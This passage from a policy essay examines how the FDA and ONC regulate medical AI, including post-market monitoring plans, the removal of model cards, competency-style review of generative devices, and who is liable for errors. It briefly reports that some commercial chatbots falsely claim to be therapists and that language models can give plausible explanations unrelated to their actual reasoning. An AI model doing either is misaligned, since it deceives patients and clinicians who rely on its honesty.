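Neither request is specific. Topol does not say whether the FDA, the companies or the hospitals should collect the data, which harms they should count, or who should withdraw a product that performs badly. This lack of detail matters most for patient-facing chatbots, because a person who asks one about chest pain at home may never tell anyone what happened next, whereas a hospital can compare a scan reading with a later biopsy. Both requests also concern newer kinds of AI more than the locked image-reading programs that make up most of the FDA's list.

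### Two more detailed proposals

Kev Coleman and Michael Pencina wrote their plan for the Paragon Health Institute, a market-oriented policy group. They worry about both overregulation and harm to patients, so they would limit extra monitoring to devices that could do significant harm and are unpredictable, meaning they may give different outputs for identical inputs.

Coleman and Pencina propose two ways to monitor devices after sale. If a device changes because it keeps learning from new data, the hospital would periodically rerun the maker's original test set and check that the results stayed within agreed limits. The tests would become less frequent as the device proved stable. If the variation is built into the model, the hospital would collect errors and safety events from actual use. Hospitals with the same device would pool summary results in a voluntary registry, which would alert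 the FDA, the maker and other members to problems. The FDA would set broad goals, and hospitals, manufacturers and technology firms would run the system.

Coleman and Pencina's plan settles much of what Topol leaves open about who does the work, but its scope looks too narrow. A locked program that gets worse because a hospital's patients have changed is still predictable in their sense, so it could fall outside the plan. Rerunning the original tests wouldn't reveal the decline, because the program would give the same answers as before. The plan does allow for tests on a hospital's own data and comparisons between hospitals, which could catch the decline if the plan covered more devices. Coleman and Pencina also expect fear of lawsuits to persuade manufacturers to take part, but a company with a weak product may prefer not to have the data.

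Ziad Obermeyer, a physician and researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, complains by contrast that the FDA's review is too slow and too closed. In *Lowering the Cost of Healthcare*, his testimony to a House committee, Obermeyer (2025) said that getting an AI product authorized costs nearly $1 million. He also considered the boundaries arbitrary, since an algorithm that reads heart tracings counts as a device while one that uses lab results for the same purpose is exempt.

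Obermeyer proposes evaluating AI the way public benchmarks do, with a shared test on which anyone can compare algorithms. He argues that because AI predicts something measurable, the FDA or a professional society could score its predictions on data that represent the whole population and that the algorithm has never seen. He wants Congress to exempt predictive algorithms from device regulation if they meet performance and safety standards suited to their risk.

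Public scores would disclose more than the present summaries, and fresh test data each year could also reveal a decline in a device's performance. Obermeyer shares some of Topol's dissatisfaction with the evidence, noting that many authorized devices rely on small datasets from a single site. But he thinks a good score could be enough to put a product on the market, while Topol keeps asking for trials in patients. Obermeyer concedes in a footnote that only a randomized trial can show an effect on patients' health. He also disclosed a stake in the idea, as a co-founder of Dandelion Health, which is building an evaluation service for heart-related AI with the American Heart Association.

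### The end of the federal model card

While these proposals circulated, another federal office, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), moved to drop an existing disclosure rule. ONC certifies electronic health record software. From January 2025, its rule required certified software that supplied a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, to give users 31 facts about the tool, often called a model card. These included who funded the tool, what data it was trained on, and how its developer had validated it and would maintain it. The rule did not require an explanation of each output.

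ONC's proposed *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* rule, known as HTI-5, would have removed 34 of the program's 60 certification criteria, along with the model card. ONC released the final rule (2026) in late October. It removed only 14 criteria, according to Pennic (2026) in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, but still dropped the model card. It also dropped the requirement that developers manage the risks of their predictive tools, including declining performance. The change takes effect on December 28, 2026.

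The rule does not change FDA clearance. It most affects tools that the FDA does not review, because the model card requirement applied to predictive tools whether or not they counted as medical devices. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) points out that for many of these tools, the federal nondiscrimination rule now sets the only minimum standard.

ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the model cards, that compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the FDA and the nondiscrimination rule. Nonalgorithmic accepts that few clinicians read the cards at the bedside, but reports that a large majority of the public comments on them opposed their removal. Some commenters said the cards' real readers were the hospital teams that buy software and check its safety. The Regulatory Review had made the same argument before the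 rule was final, and suggested keeping the disclosures in a machine-readable form that hospitals could check continuously.

The critics have the stronger argument, because a purchasing committee can use a document even if no doctor opens it during a shift. Hospitals can still demand the same facts in their contracts, and a large one probably has the lawyers and data scientists to do it. A small rural hospital may have to accept whatever the vendor discloses.

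## Generative AI and the new rules Topol has proposed

Nearly every device discussed so far does one job. IDx-DR looks for one disease in one kind of photograph, so the FDA could agree on a sensitivity target and check whether the software met it. Generative AI, which produces text, images or other content in response to a prompt, is much harder to test this way because one model can do many jobs.

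Suppose a hospital buys a chatbot that reads a chest scan, drafts a note for the patient's record and suggests treatment. Device law requires the maker to state an intended use, and the FDA judges the evidence for that use. Even if the maker named all three tasks and tested each one, a doctor might ask about a shadow on the liver at the edge of the scan, or about the patient's rash, and the chatbot would probably answer. Separate tests would also miss errors that carry over from one task to the next. If the chatbot misreads the scan, it may repeat the mistake in the note and base its treatment advice on it.

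Topol and Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard Medical School jointly supervised a 2023 *Nature* article in which Moor, Banerjee and colleagues expected "generalist medical AI" to reason through tasks it had not seen before. *Evaluating commercial multimodal AI for diabetic eye screening* has since tested something similar, giving retinal images to general-purpose commercial models that had not been adapted to the task. The models had some success, but the researchers did not try them in a working clinic and thought their results probably overestimated performance.

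FDA staff recognize the problem. Aldo Badano, who directs an FDA laboratory division, told an advisory committee that open-ended inputs and outputs make it hard to define a product's intended use, according to RAPS, the news service of a society for regulatory professionals. The FDA has usually had makers test software on a representative sample of inputs and outputs, but with generative AI the range "may be too large for such testing to be practical," according to the agency's August 2026 discussion paper, quoted in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026).

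Generative AI is difficult to regulate more because of its wide range of uses than because of the technology. A generative program that only drafts reports on chest X-rays has a fairly clear intended use, and the FDA could compare its drafts with radiologists' reports. Even so, MedTech Dive reported in September 2026 that the agency had not yet authorized a generative device.

### What Meskó and Topol asked for in 2023

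Meskó and Topol argued that regulators should treat large language models differently from the medical AI already on sale. They noted that regulators did not cover tokenization, the way a model splits text into small units, but it is hard to see why a device regulator should care about that if the answers are safe. Their arguments about how broadly the models can be used and how quickly companies add new abilities were more persuasive. They opposed halting development and sided with the computer scientist Andrew Ng against a 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models.

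Their first recommendation was a new regulatory category for language models. They did not say what evidence a product in that category would need, or whether the requirements would be stricter than those for a 510(k) device. The FDA has not created such a category. The law firm Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) concludes that the agency does not appear to intend a separate standard of evidence for generative AI.

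Meskó and Topol also wanted guidance for companies and hospitals that add a language model to an existing product. It was unclear how the FDA would treat an authorized device after its maker had built a chatbot into it. They sensibly wanted the rules to cover future models that analyze sound and video as well as text, but they didn't discuss software that acts on its own conclusions, for example by ordering a test.

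Another recommendation, a framework for distinguishing models trained on medical data from those trained for other purposes, has held up poorly. The paper that proposed it reports that GPT-4, a general-purpose model, scored over 85% on US medical licensing questions, which is evidence against relying on that distinction. The purpose a company trained a model for is a poor guide to what the model can do or how people will use it.

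Finally, they proposed regulating the companies that develop language models instead of every version of a model, as in the FDA's Pre-Cert program. This approach is attractive because companies can release new versions faster than the FDA can review them. But the FDA had already abandoned Pre-Cert when the paper appeared. The proposal is also hard to reconcile with Topol's demand for trials, because a trial tests a particular version, and a company with excellent procedures can still release a bad one.

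### Chatbots that make no medical claims

Meskó and Topol conceded that a regulator needs to act only if developers claim a medical purpose for their model, or if somebody develops, adapts or directs a model toward one. They accepted that the popular chatbots of 2023 might meet neither condition, but thought versions trained on medical data would probably meet at least one.

Meskó and Topol's test is close to how device law already works, and it leaves out much of what worried them. They warned that a model can produce a made-up diagnosis or treatment, worded so confidently that a layperson believes it. That danger is the same whether or not the company advertises the chatbot for health. MedTech Dive cites a study in *JMIR Mental Health* in which nearly a quarter of language model users said they had used one for mental health. William Agnew, an AI ethics researcher at Carnegie Mellon University,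 told an FDA committee that some commercial chatbots falsely claim to be therapists. It is unclear whether such a claim would count under the test if the chatbot generated it without the company's approval.

Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a nonprofit for young adults with chronic conditions, wants more oversight of chatbots regardless of how companies market them. The best defense of Topol's 2023 concession is that without some limit, the FDA might have to review any software that can discuss illness, perhaps including search engines. But regulators could oversee chatbots without reviewing them before sale or authorizing the whole chatbot as a device, by requiring companies to collect and report serious harms from health conversations. Topol's later request in *Daedalus* for ongoing monitoring of AI that patients use without a clinician is consistent with this approach and goes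 further than his concession.

### The January 2026 guidances

In January 2026, the FDA moved the boundary of its device rules the other way by revising its guidance on wellness products and on clinical decision support software, which advises clinicians.

Congress had already excluded some decision support software from the definition of a device. To be excluded, software must work from medical information without analyzing medical images or signals, and it must advise a health professional and let them independently review the basis for the advice. In 2022, the FDA interpreted this to mean that software offering a single recommendation was generally a device. Under its 2026 guidance, the agency does not intend to enforce the device rules against such software when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

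For the hospital chatbot, the likely result differs by task:

| Task | Likely treatment by the FDA |
|---|---|
| Reading the scan | Device, because the software analyzes a medical image |
| Drafting a note from the doctor's dictation | Usually outside the device rules |
| Suggesting treatment to a doctor | Possibly outside the device rules, if the doctor can check the basis |
| Suggesting treatment to a patient | Device, if the maker intends that use |

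Under the wellness guidance, a noninvasive wearable that estimates blood pressure or oxygen levels can now count as a wellness product if its maker intends it only for wellness and not for diagnosing or managing disease. Some generative features were already outside FDA review. For example, MedTech Dive reports that Dexcom added AI-written wellness advice to its over-the-counter glucose sensors in 2024 and said the feature did not require a submission.

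The best argument for loosening the decision support rule is that the old version rewarded bad design. If only one drug suited a patient, a maker could avoid device review by having its software list a second, worse drug beside it, which made no patient safer. Fewer reviews of low-risk software would also give the understaffed FDA more time for riskier products.

The argument against leaving this software outside the device rules is that safety then depends entirely on a doctor's ability to check the advice. That is reasonable for software that looks up a published guideline and shows the relevant page. It is less reasonable for a language model, which can give a plausible explanation that has little to do with how it reached its answer, and a busy doctor may accept it. Hospitals also have no FDA summary to read for software outside the device rules, and the federal model card requirement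 is about to end for many of these tools. For generative products, the case against leaving them outside the rules seems stronger.

Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at Honigman, told MedTech Dive that the FDA had not changed how it treats software that does count as a device. Topol does not appear to have published a response to either guidance. His complaint in *Daedalus* about permissive oversight concerns how devices are cleared, so it can't be taken as a response to the guidances.

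### Certifying AI the way medicine certifies people

For software that remains under review, Rajpurkar and Topol (2025) proposed certifying the AI system, whereas Meskó and Topol had wanted to regulate the company. Their *Lancet* article, *A clinical certification pathway for generalist medical AI systems*, borrowed the term "certification", which medicine normally uses for people.

Other researchers have proposed similar schemes, though Topol's may differ in the details. Eric Bressman, an internist at the University of Pennsylvania, and his colleagues proposed in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in 2025 that AI should go through something like clinical licensure. Awesome Capital's *Should The FDA Require “Clinical Licensure” of AI Tools For Doctors?* (2026) describes a "road to licensure" that begins with rigorous training before release. Bressman's group modeled the proposal on the oversight of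 advanced practitioners such as nurse practitioners, who have a defined scope of practice and in many states work under a doctor's supervision. Licensing could replace FDA clearance or add to it. The group aimed the proposal at generative AI, since existing rules can handle many single-purpose programs.

Bakul Patel of Google and David Blumenthal of Harvard made a similar argument in *JAMA Health Forum*. Craven (2026) reports in *Experts propose new framework for overseeing genAI health tools* that they want continuous learning, regular assessments and supervised practice, and that they call current device frameworks "ill equipped" for these tools. Google develops generative AI models and has an interest in how they are regulated.

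Under such a scheme, the hospital chatbot might first take an exam covering a wide range of cases. It could then work under doctors who approved every note and treatment plan. If it performed well, the licensing body might let it handle routine follow-up with less supervision, and would withdraw that permission if it failed a later test.

This approach is attractive because medicine already judges general ability this way. No exam covers every patient a doctor will meet, so doctors are tested on a broad sample of cases and then work under supervision for years. Because a generative model can be asked an unlimited range of questions, this is more realistic than testing every use.

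But the comparison with doctors is weak in several ways. A doctor who can handle a hard case can usually handle an easy one, but this may not be true of a model. High scores can also mislead. Meskó and Topol described a Google model that set a record of 67.6% on US medical licensing questions, but human evaluators found key gaps in its answers. A company can also replace a model overnight with one that hasn't been examined. And a fault in a model could affect patients at every hospital that uses it, not just one doctor's patients. Supervised practice and repeat testing are therefore more valuable than the examination itself.

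US states license doctors, while the FDA regulates products. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some lawyers question the agency's authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties.

### The FDA's competency approach

The FDA took up part of this idea in *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper it released on August 18, 2026. The agency was considering an approach "inspired, at a high level, by how human clinicians are evaluated and credentialed", and it cited several studies that favored such an approach. It is unclear whether Topol's proposal influenced the agency. On its web page for the paper, the FDA stresses that the paper is not draft guidance and does not propose a policy change.

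The paper sets out a grid for judging risk. One axis is what the software does, and Lenz (2026) lists its four levels in *Regulating a Moving Target*. The hospital chatbot could be at any level. It might explain a term in a scan report (non-directive), tell a patient to change a dose (action-directing), enter a prescription under a clinician's supervision (action-taking), or prescribe without supervision (fully autonomous). Directive advice still counts as directive if it comes with a disclaimer such as "talk to your doctor." The other axis is how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be.

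The maker would then test the finished product in two stages. The first, benchmarking, uses standard, reusable sets of questions or cases to measure clinical knowledge, analysis and safe behavior. The second, clinical confirmation, checks whether the product also works with real patients and users. The FDA suggests methods for this stage such as retrospective tests on real patient data, conversations with people acting as patients, review by clinicians, prospective studies, and shadow deployment, in which the software runs alongside normal care without influencing it. Digital Health Insights reports that independent adjudicators might run the initial tests and that makers might have to repeat the benchmarks later.

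Bressman and colleagues presented licensing as a possible alternative to clearance. The FDA would borrow the style of assessment but keep the device rules. Lenz, a specialist in device regulation, thinks benchmarking and clinical confirmation are essentially new names for the verification and validation that makers already do. She also points out that makers need to set a passing standard in advance, and that the paper does not explain how to do that for a product whose answers vary.

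The choice of confirmation method would matter more to Topol's concerns than the name of the approach. Of the listed methods, only prospective studies could show whether patients do better, and the FDA has not decided when it would require them. A chatbot could be competent in the FDA's sense and still have no proven benefit, much like earlier image-reading devices.

The agency also asked whether it might accept more uncertainty before sale in return for stronger monitoring afterward. Lenz says the FDA has suggested this trade before but has been reluctant to make it. The agency's TEMPO (Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes) pilot already goes further by exempting participating companies from premarket authorization while they collect real-world data. One participant is Limbic, whose AI voice agent provides cognitive behavioral therapy by phone.

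Many companies will build their devices on a foundation model, a general model that another firm developed. The FDA would let that firm voluntarily file confidential information about its model, and device makers could cite that information with permission. Covington notes that the device maker would still have to evaluate the finished product. Voluntary filing is a weakness because a device maker may not know when its supplier has changed the model. The FDA asked how contracts and technical controls might help.

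### Who should answer for errors?

The FDA accepted comments until October 19, 2026, and RAPS's *GenAI* counted more than 500, with widely differing advice. The AMA, the largest association of American doctors, called for oversight based on risk. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business group, supported the risk grid in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) but objected to the word "competency". It wants makers to test their software on specific clinical tasks, such as gathering a patient's history or recognizing an urgent case, so that nobody assumes the software has a doctor's general ability.

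That is a good objection to loose language, and testing by task would produce clearer results. But it doesn't solve the problem of unplanned questions unless the software also refuses tasks it wasn't tested on. The Chamber also feared that small differences in how a maker describes its product could lead to very different requirements, and asked the FDA not to let the grid become a new classification system. AdvaMed, the trade association for device makers, is more skeptical of new rules. RAPS quotes its view that the current framework is "likely sufficiently robust" and that extra regulation could hinder progress.

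Doctors' and hospitals' groups disagreed with developers over who should be responsible for generative AI medical devices. Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that provider groups want the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the products' safety and performance, arguing that these companies are best placed to evaluate them. The Chamber, whose members include developers and health systems, asked the FDA to consider whether a qualified person reviews the output before anyone acts on it.

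These positions are partly compatible, but they conflict when the reviewer misses an error. If a maker provides less evidence because a doctor will check each answer, the maker can later say that the doctor should have caught the error. The providers have the better argument for faults that no single doctor could detect, such as a model that gives slightly worse advice after an update. Doctors should still be responsible for ignoring an obvious mistake, and hospitals for using a product outside its stated purpose. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that vendors should supply products that keep working well, which in her experience is "not always happening". She also said that hospitals should vet the products and use them responsibly.

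Meskó and Topol raised the same question in 2023, asking whether developers, clinicians or institutions should be liable when AI advice harms a patient, but they did not answer it. The FDA can't fully answer it either, because malpractice is mostly a matter of state law.

The FDA does not appear to have issued any decision on generative AI since the comments closed. Covington warns that formal policy could take months or years, noting that the agency published a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and its main guidance only years later. The FDA has given some generative products breakthrough designation, which gives a company closer contact with reviewers and priority review but does not permit it to sell the product. *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026) announced this designation in November for software that drafts radiology reports. In April, the FDA had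 refused Harrison.ai's petition for exemptions from 510(k) review.
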